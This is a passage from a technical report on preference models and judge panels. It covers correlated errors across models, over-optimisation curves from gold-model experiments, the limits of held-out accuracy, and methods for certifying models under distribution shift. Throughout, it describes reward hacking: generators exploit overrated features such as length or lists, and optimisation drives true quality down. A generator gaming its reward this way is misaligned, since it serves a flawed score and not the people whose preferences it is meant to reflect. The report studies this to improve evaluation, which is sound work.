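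The likely cause is that the models extrapolate in the same way. In the human data, preferred summaries of Reddit posts were slightly longer than rejected ones. Suppose five models learn from this that each extra word is worth between 0.09 and 0.11 points. They add between 0.9 and 1.1 points to a summary with 10 extra words, and between 5.4 and 6.6 points to one with 60. Disagreement grows from 0.2 to 1.2 points, but even the lowest estimate gives the longer summary a large bonus. This explanation works less well for lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

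### What four or five real judges are worth

Afrin and Shihab used a panel of four preference models, built on three families of language model, to select the best of 32 responses from each of two small generators. They estimated that the panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. It overrated the selected response 33% less than a single judge did with one generator and 46% less with the other, but the gap in quality between the selected response and the best one available shrank by only 10% and 16%. The panel also contained different models from the single judge, so its size may not explain all of these changes.

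The figure of 1.5 is also less informative than it looks, because the "true" quality came from another preference model. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in such a standard can't be distinguished from an error shared by every judge. Suppose four judges and the standard all have independent errors with a variance of 1. Each judge's measured error then has a variance of 2, and each pair of measured errors has a covariance of 1, so the measured correlation is 0.5. The four judges appear to be worth only 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent judges, although they share no errors. The bias can go the other way too, because an error that the standard shares with the judges cancels out of the measurement. Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two anchors, but it requires the anchors' errors to be independent.

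Their other audit avoids this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. For each of 120 test problems, a panel of five judges chose among 32 attempts by a generator that got only 3% of its attempts right. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt. Selecting by the panel's average score gave a correct attempt for 10% of problems, and selecting by the judge that had done best on earlier problems gave one for 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the panel did better than the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

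None of the more sophisticated ways of combining the scores reliably beat averaging them. One of them, CARE, tries to estimate the judges' shared errors from the scores by making assumptions about their structure. It selected a correct attempt for 9.2% of problems. This is only one test with a weak generator, and mathematical correctness differs from human preference, but the panel in this test missed most of the good answers available to it.

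### Models from different companies

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% and 13%.

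Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessers. The cause of shared errors matters to someone studying why models are alike, but the errors mislead a developer who relies on agreement whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for the company. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

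Shared errors also distort evaluation. When a model judged other models using its own answers as the answer key, it marked their wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. Stronger models lost credit when they correctly answered questions that the judge had got wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a voting panel of nine language models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. On RewardBench, where the models chose between two responses,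 the nine votes were worth 2.0.

Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9. Stronger models have since replaced the ones Kohli tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives some reason to expect that newer models share even more errors, but neither paper tested them.

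All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and only 63.1% of the others. A developer could therefore trust the unanimous answers more. But without the human labels, the developer wouldn't know that these answers were right about 91% of the time and might assume that the figure was 99.98%.

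Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The comparison with models favours people, because answers were judged against the majority answer of 100 annotators. Any mistake that most of those annotators shared was counted as correct, so the human figure doesn't reflect it.

### If there is no truth to get wrong

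Someone who shares Steiner's view that people have no unique set of true values could reply that if there is no true quality, there can be no shared error about it, and the two accounts of A and B above don't describe different facts.

This reply doesn't apply to predictions such as what most British home cooks would choose, because the quality q in Afrin and Shihab's proof can be any quantity the judges are meant to predict.

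The reply is stronger for questions about values where nobody can name such a quantity, but a version of the problem remains. Suppose five preference models all give lists high scores, while a sixth reasonable model, which nobody included, marks most lists down as padding. An AI that follows the five will do badly on a reasonable interpretation of what people want, which Steiner's Relative Goodhart counts as a failure. The five sets of scores contain no sign of this failure. The developer could add the sixth model, but only after somebody has thought of it. The easy ways to get more models, such as changing the random seed or going to another company, often produce models that reward the same features.

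So denying true preferences turns a shared error into a missing model, and finding the missing model still requires evidence from outside the group.

### Do people's objections supply the standard?

People may already provide such evidence when they look at an exploit and reject it. If news summaries start leaving out the numbers, for example, readers can suspect that something has gone wrong without access to a true reward function.

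This evidence is weak for the five exploits, however. Eisenstein and colleagues identified them by hand, partly by comparing the outputs with the human data, and their main results include no human ratings of the exploits. A large departure from the data shows that a generator is writing unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show that readers dislike that text, and some chatbot users may well prefer lists.

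A developer could find out by showing new labellers pairs of summaries, one ordinary and one doubled. If most choose the ordinary summary, the ensemble has failed at its task of predicting labellers' choices. If most choose the doubled one, the ensemble predicted correctly, and anyone who still calls that summary an exploit must be using a different standard, such as what labellers would choose after reading the whole post carefully.

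In both cases the new judgements come from outside the ensemble, so they can serve as an anchor and show that a particular kind of output lies outside the domain. But people can only object to exploits they notice, and labellers who fall for a confident tone once will probably fall for it again. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the domain, and it can't replace the random sample of judgements that a stated tolerance requires.

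## How far does accuracy on held-out human judgements carry?

The usual evidence for a preference model is its held-out accuracy, the share of human comparisons kept out of training that it predicts correctly. Developers often report this accuracy by subject, and readers can easily take the table as a statement of where to trust the model, such as on mathematics more than on code. Since the comparisons come from people, the table can also reveal errors that a group of models would share. The strength of this evidence depends on how many comparisons are behind each figure and whether the later use resembles the test.

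### Accuracy by subject

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to rank language models, tested two preference models on human votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One was the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the other was a private model that Arena had trained on more than five million human comparisons. The 95% intervals in the table were added for this report.

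| Subject | Comparisons | Public model | 95% interval | Private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 50.4–64.2% | 73.9% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 54.6–64.6% | 74.2% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 65.5% | 58.9–72.1% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 62.7–78.9% | 87.5% |

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/N). For coding this is √(0.573 × 0.427/195), or 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The public model may therefore be little better than a coin toss on coding, or about as good as it is on the other expert subjects. The gap between mathematics and coding is 13.5 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 24.2. That interval is slightly too confident, because this is the largest of six possible gaps and so the most likely to be partly due to chance. Measuring accuracy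 to within three points either way would take about 1,000 comparisons per subject.

Inconsistent voters can't explain the public model's low score on coding, since the private model predicted 73.9% of the same votes. The private model may have an advantage because it learned from similar voters. Four of the researchers are affiliated with Arena.

Accuracy also depends on how the pairs were chosen. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a model usually has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The same public model scores 96.4% on the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, but it predicts only 59.6% of votes on everyday requests, where guessing would score 50%. Both figures can be right, because an answer deliberately made worse is easier to spot than the weaker of two competent ones.

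The table from *DualEval* lacks some of the information needed to state a domain of trust. It covers Arena voters, who may differ from a product's users. It leaves out comparisons without a clear winner, where a good model should give the two answers nearly equal scores. It counts a mistake between two similar answers the same as a preference for a dangerous answer over a safe one. Finally, the answers were not selected by searching for high scores, so the table doesn't show how accurate the model is on answers selected that way.

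These gaps matter even for evaluation, the least demanding use. Li and colleagues used the scores from each of the two preference models to rank 18 language models on 500 everyday requests, and the rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. Averaging over many prompts removes random errors, but not a preference for one system's style that recurs on every prompt.

### The gold-model experiment

The best-known measurements of what optimisation does to a preference model come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To measure over-optimisation, a researcher has to keep checking the true quality of outputs as their scores rise, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a preference model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the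 one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a text generator against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues compared different amounts of optimisation by measuring how far the generator had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each output of the new generator has a probability under the new generator and another under the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, in units called nats. If a generator stops producing half of its former outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

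For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats the same formula as an upper limit, since the actual divergence can be lower. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large n is.

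With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak and falls back to zero at 25 nats. Halving β would double the highest gold score and allow four times the divergence before the score began to decline.

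Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

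The divergence doesn't measure optimisation pressure in general. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further than best-of-n selection did for the same gain. A generator can also change in ways that affect neither score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot. A figure such as "6 nats" therefore means little without a stated method.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with a variance of 1. An output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will then score an average of 2 points above average on the gold model. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two, but the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, however high the proxy score goes.

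A decline occurs only if the proxy's errors get worse as the outputs become more unusual. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, for example when a proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where longer answers are better.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment counts an error as success if the proxy shares it with the gold model. Shared errors are plausible because the proxies and the gold model had the same GPT-3 architecture. The ensemble experiment by Coste and colleagues has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that a proxy can fail a standard it was trained to predict, but not at what divergence people would start to object.

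### What later studies found

The pattern also appears in direct alignment methods, which train the generator on the comparisons themselves, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of people's. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

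Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the results show more clearly that returns diminish quickly than which curve they follow.

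The rule is based on a model by Aouad and colleagues in which M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about any others. If the outputs' true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the expected reward of the best of those 2M is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times the data raises it by 37%. Real preference models generalise to outputs they haven't seen. The theory accounts for this only crudely, by letting one output be a possible answer to several prompts. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences, or on generators trained by reinforcement learning.

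Fresh comparisons help because a developer can retrain the preference model on the kind of text that the generator now writes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a fixed total distance d into k rounds, with a new preference model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69βd, while going from ten to eleven adds about 0.10βd. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

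### A small average error with a bad optimum

A preference model can pass almost any held-out test and still ruin a generator optimised against it. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and a generator writes decent answers worth 0.6 in 90% of cases, excellent answers worth 0.9 in 9.9%, and flawed answers worth 0 in the remaining 0.1%. The preference model scores the decent and excellent answers correctly but gives the flawed ones a score of 1.

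On the generator's ordinary outputs, the model's average error is 0.001, and it ranks only about 0.2% of random pairs wrongly. A test with 400 random comparisons would contain no flawed answer at all 45% of the time. Now let the model select the best of n answers:

| n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
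| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

True quality rises and then falls, as in the gold-model experiments. With no limit on how far reinforcement learning could move the generator, it would end up writing the flawed answer every time. Regret, the difference in true quality between the best available policy and the one optimisation produces, is 0.9, the highest possible in this example.

A low expected error on the training distribution can't by itself guarantee low regret. For any average error ε above zero, suppose the generator writes some worthless output with a probability below ε. A preference model that ranks that output first but is right about everything else has an average error below ε, and the policy that maximises its score is as bad as possible.

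A guarantee does exist if no output is rare. If every possible output has a probability of at least p, an average error of ε means that no single output has an error greater than ε/p. The highest-scoring output can then be at most 2ε/p worse than the best one, because the model may overrate the first by ε/p and underrate the second by as much. For a system that chooses among a few fixed replies, each with a probability of at least 5%, an average error of 0.001 means that its choice is at most 0.04 worse than the best reply. But if each token of a 100-token reply has a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about one in 10^30, which makes the bound useless.

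The argument proves that this failure is possible, not that it is common. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately place errors where they do the most harm, but an optimiser searching for high scores tends to find whatever overrated outputs exist, and the falling gold scores show that real proxies contain them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for best-of-n selection with an imperfect preference model. With the ideal n, the method can be the best possible, provided the original generator is likely enough to write good answers, but with a large n the model's errors provably degrade its results. Limiting how far the generator may move or deliberately searching for overrated outputs can rule out the worst cases, but measuring accuracy on a random sample does neither.

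### Does benchmark accuracy predict results?

Even without a guarantee, accuracy might predict in practice which preference models work well. Malik and colleagues tested this on 113 preference models. A generator wrote 16 answers to each question from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and each preference model selected one. A preference model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

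This is good evidence for mild selection, since best-of-16 moves a generator by at most 1.8 nats. But the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Most of the tasks also had checkable answers, so the result is better evidence about recognising correct answers than about predicting taste.

Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained generators against 17 of the preference models. The lowest-scoring models produced worse generators, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they had a different base model from the generator. Generators also did worse when the preference model had been trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues conclude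 that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend copying the training recipe of a top-scoring preference model instead of using the model itself.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal loss on held-out data would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this among proxies that shared an architecture and a source of labels. Later comparisons of less similar models count against it. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same generator with two preference models of similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the generator's performance on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

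A better score can accompany a worse result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), preference models that write out their verdicts were more accurate on a fixed test when they reasoned before answering, but they usually produced worse generators than those that answered immediately. Some models stopped partway through training worked better than the finished versions. A learned gold model judged these results too, so they may not hold for people. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a standard Bradley–Terry model gave its selected answers higher scores than two alternatives gave theirs. Its selections nevertheless received the lowest gold scores, so a model's high score for the answer it selects is not evidence that the selection was good.

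One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Misranking two bad answers does little harm if a good answer still ranks above both, but ranking a common type of bad answer first can redirect the whole training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights mistakes by the harm they would do in training. The weighted measures usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

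A preference model's vulnerability to particular exploits also matters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a generator trained with a 7-billion-parameter preference model learned to write longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. Preference models with higher scores on the original RewardBench didn't always produce better results. These studies support using accuracy to reject poor preference models, but not to choose among good ones or decide how hard to optimise against them.

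### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Another common summary is the correlation between a model's scores and reference scores over a whole dataset. This can be fairly high even if the model is bad at choosing between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

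The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 because some prompts get good answers from every system and others get bad ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Differences within prompts accounted for the remaining 26% and 19%, and contributed √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. If GPT-5 had been unable to tell which of the four answers to a prompt was better, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

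Selection depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg found that GPT-5's choices achieved 21% of the possible gain, where 0% means choosing at random and 100% means always choosing the best answer. For example, if four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice is worth 0.74 on average, and achieving 21% of the possible gain raises that only to about 0.78.

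Many of GPT-5's scores were tied because it used only about 20 different values. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two answers was better, it achieved 61.2% of the possible gain on 7,000 pairs, compared with 21.1% when it scored the same answers separately. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and the gains were less reliable in stricter tests with four answers. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset without checking them against human votes, so the figures measure only agreement with those scores.

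This criticism applies less to held-out accuracy on pairs, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. But high accuracy on pairs may come mostly from easy ones, and selecting from a larger set is harder. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when it compares the best answer with any one alternative, and its errors are independent. It will rank the best answer above four alternatives only 41% of the time, and above seven only 21% of the time. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found such a drop in accuracy when language models judged the work of research agents. The drop was largest when the judges had to compare the agents' long records of searching and reasoning.

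### Models that have rarely seen failure

A test can also miss bad behaviour because examples of it are scarce. This is a particular problem in robotics, where failures waste time and can break equipment, and researchers often filter them out of their data. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared human evaluators' rankings with those of three embodied reward models, which score videos of a robot carrying out an instruction. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on tasks with tools, where guessing would give 50%.

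All three models also tended to err in the same direction, giving high scores to behaviour that people would reject, including unsafe contact and shortcuts that only looked like success. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but every model's score kept rising, apparently because the lid was still getting closer to the table.

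Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in the training data. When they showed videos of real failures to one of the models before asking it to score new videos, its rankings agreed better with people's and it made fewer serious mistakes. A table of accuracy by task would have shown that the models were weak with tools, but not that they overrated bad behaviour, which is the kind of error an optimiser exploits.

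## Can a model be certified on new inputs without new labels?

Held-out accuracy measures a preference model's accuracy on the kind of text that labellers have already judged. Developers also want to know how the model will do on new text, such as a generator's latest outputs. A generator can write a million new answers overnight, but collecting human judgements of them is slow and expensive. It would therefore help if developers could certify the model using only old judgements and unlabelled new text.

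### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose labellers have compared only answers under 500 words, and have always picked the more detailed one. The new answers are 1,000 words long. People may prefer more detail at any length, or they may prefer more detail up to 500 words and less beyond that. Both rules fit every label. If a preference model picks the more detailed answer in 70% of the new pairs, it is right 70% of the time under the first rule and 30% under the second. Whatever the model predicts, the two accuracies add up to 100%, so under one of the rules it is wrong at least half the time. We can't tell from the new answers which rule holds, and more comparisons of short answers wouldn't help.

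Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into a proof that covers every learning method. The proof holds even if people judge old and new inputs by the same rule, an assumption known as covariate shift. It also holds when the old and new inputs look alike. In one construction, the old inputs are the odd-numbered points on a line and the new ones are the even-numbered points. Every old point has the label 0. The new points may all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and in either case a single rule labels both old and new points.

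Text resembles this construction because a new answer almost never matches an old one word for word. As Ben-David and Luu's group point out, any set of labels is then consistent with a single shared rule, so assuming that such a rule exists doesn't rule out any set of labels.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a related result by Ben-David and Urner for a setting where one new label would be enough to find the right rule. Without that label, a learner needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|) old and new examples combined, where ε is the tolerated error, δ is the tolerated chance of failure and |X| is the number of possible inputs. If each answer has 100 tokens and each token has two possibilities, |X| is about 10^30. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner needs at least about 870 trillion examples.

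### The domain-adaptation bound

A certificate therefore needs an assumption about how new judgements relate to old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, isolated that assumption in a single term. Leaving out a correction for sample size, their bound is

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + D + λ

The first term on the right is one minus held-out accuracy. The other two depend on a set of candidate rules, such as all those a certain kind of network could represent. D is the largest difference, across all pairs of candidates, between how often the two disagree on new inputs and how often they disagree on old ones. Measuring D requires no labels, and a developer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any single candidate achieves.

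To prove the bound, let h be the candidate that achieves λ. On a new input, the model can be wrong only if it disagrees with h or h is itself wrong. The model's rate of disagreement with h is at most D higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, the two disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding D to these error rates gives the bound.

Suppose a preference model is wrong on 20% of old pairs, and D is 5%. If the best candidate is wrong on 1% of old pairs and 1% of new ones, λ is 2% and the model's new error is at most 27%. If the best candidate is wrong on 5% of old pairs and 25% of new ones, λ is 30% and the bound is 55%, which is useless because a coin toss is wrong only 50% of the time. The developer could have the same labels and the same new text in both cases.

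One of the two terms in λ is an error rate on new inputs, so nobody can measure it without new labels. A developer who had new labels could use them to measure the model's own error directly, and wouldn't need the bound.

Disagreement among labellers weakens the bound further. If 27% of individual picks go against the majority, even a rule that always predicts the majority is wrong 27% of the time on both old and new pairs. λ adds these two error rates, so it is at least 54%, and the bound is useless for individual picks. It can only help with claims about what the majority would choose.

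*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that a different training goal removes the first term. The developer trains the model to disagree with each candidate on new inputs no more often than that candidate gets the old labels wrong. If D stayed at 5%, the bound would fall from 27% to about 7%. But λ remains, and in the worst case no method can avoid it.

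Another approach is to give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the new text. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this for preference models and reports higher accuracy on the current generator's outputs without new labels. But this improvement isn't guaranteed in general. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with identical old labels and identical new inputs. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

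### Permission to abstain

A model that may abstain on some inputs can have a stronger guarantee. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm, Rejectron, that starts with an ordinary classifier trained on the old labels. It then searches for another candidate rule that agrees with the classifier on the old inputs but often disagrees with it on the new ones. It abstains on the new inputs where the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. In the example above, suppose the classifier has learned to pick the more detailed of two short answers. The rule "more detail up to 500 words, then less" agrees with the classifier on every short pair but disagrees with it on 70% of the long ones, and "more detail at any length" disagrees with it on the other 30%. Rejectron would therefore abstain on all the long pairs.

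The method assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity and doesn't change. It then certifies that the share of old inputs it refuses plus the share of all new inputs that it accepts and gets wrong is at most ε. If ε is 5% and the method accepts 6% of new inputs, it could be wrong on five-sixths of those it accepts.

The only limit on how often the method refuses new inputs is its refusal rate on old inputs plus the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

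Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee is unusually strong for this subject because it holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the new inputs. Training a generator against a preference model is an adversarial search of this kind. But their method, Rejectron, selects which inputs to refuse after seeing them, so the developer has to run it again if the generator then trains against the accepted region.

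The other conditions are harder for preference models to meet. The achievable ε is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of labels and d measures the complexity of the class. Ignoring constants, ε is 10% when d is 100 and n is 10,000. For a network with billions of weights, d probably exceeds any number of comparisons a developer could buy. The guarantee also weakens if no candidate is perfect. When the best one is wrong on a share η of both old and new inputs, the method can't guarantee rates of error and refusal below the order of √η, which is around 10% when η is 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against relying on abstention when refusals would fall mainly on one group of people.

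### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the algorithm reject all the new inputs at once. If it accepts, its classifier must have low error on them, and it must accept with high probability when the old and new inputs come from the same distribution. One version compares the averages of the input features, and of products of those features, between the old and new data. It rejects if they differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the old labels.

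This method makes no assumptions about the distribution of new inputs, but Klivans and colleagues' results cover only old inputs with specific distributions, such as the normal distribution, and simple rules, such as small decision trees or a weighted sum of features compared with a threshold. If no candidate fits both old and new labels perfectly, the certified error is ε plus a constant multiple of λ. They prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of the order of λ.

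Running time is also a limit. For one of the general results on threshold rules, it grows roughly as d^(1/ε²), where d is now the number of features. With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 10^200 steps, ignoring constants. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to networks with real-valued outputs, which are closer to a preference model's scores. Its fastest algorithm handles networks with one hidden layer, under conditions on the old inputs.

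The definition also allows an algorithm to reject whenever the two distributions differ at all. Reinforcement learning changes the distribution by design, so a valid algorithm could reject every batch from a newly trained generator.

### Training a critic to disagree

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) offer an error bound that developers can compute for large networks. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic represents a pessimistic guess about the true rule. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of old pairs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old pairs and 18% of new ones. Adding the 15-point gap to the old error gives an estimated limit of 35% on the new error. With 2,000 old and 2,000 new pairs, a 99% confidence level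 adds 7.6 points.

The members of an ordinary ensemble may all reward longer answers. The critic improves on such an ensemble because its training favors finding the rule under which answers get worse as they get longer.

The bound assumes that, from old inputs to new ones, the model's error rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend the assumption by arguing that the true rule isn't chosen to make a particular classifier fail, so there will usually be some simple critic for which disagreement rises more than error.

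Their experiments with image classifiers on 11 datasets support this. In ordinary cases, the bound held 98.9% of the time when the critic used the classifier's final scores, and every time when it used the classifier's full internal features. Four competing methods estimated the error more closely on average, but their estimates were too low in 70% to 88% of cases.

The bound was less reliable for classifiers trained to produce similar internal features on old and new inputs. It held only 75% of the time for these classifiers when using final scores, because a critic working from such features can't easily treat the two sets differently. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, had already constructed an example in which the features are similar and the error on old inputs is small, but the error on new inputs is not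 small.

Optimisation weakens Rosenfeld and Garg's defence. Training a generator against a preference model pushes it towards inputs that the model scores too highly, whereas people don't choose their preferences to make the model fail. The image experiments include no such optimisation. *ODD* (2025) also shows that the bound needs an added term, λ, if the old and new judging rules differ. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the bound's accuracy depends on how well the critic's training finds the largest disagreement, so a badly trained critic makes the model look safer than it is.

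### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range around each prediction that is wide enough to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It doesn't need a simple true rule.

Suppose a language model rates answers from 1 to 5, and a developer wants ranges that contain the average human rating. The developer collects human ratings for 99 answers not used in training and records how far the model's rating was from the human average on each. The developer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is 0.8 points, the range for a new answer that the model rates 3.6 is 2.8 to 4.4.

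This works because the new answer's error brings the total number of errors to 100. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 answers is equally probable, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is very inaccurate, though the ranges will then be wide.

Like an overall accuracy figure, the 90% is an average, so coverage can be much lower on difficult answers.

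Selecting answers for high scores breaks exchangeability. Suppose the model overrates 5% of answers so badly that they outscore all the others and their predicted ranges miss the human ratings. Coverage can still be 90% on random answers. But a set of 16 candidates includes at least one overrated answer 56% of the time, and an overrated answer is then selected, so coverage among best-of-16 winners is at most 44%. With 100 candidates, it is below 1%. The developer could restore the guarantee by collecting new labels, in the form of human ratings of best-of-16 winners.

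*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies this problem when people use a model to design proteins and then rely on its predictions about them. The new inputs depend on the training data because the model helped choose them. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) adds that the shift should get worse with more optimisation.

### Correcting for the shift

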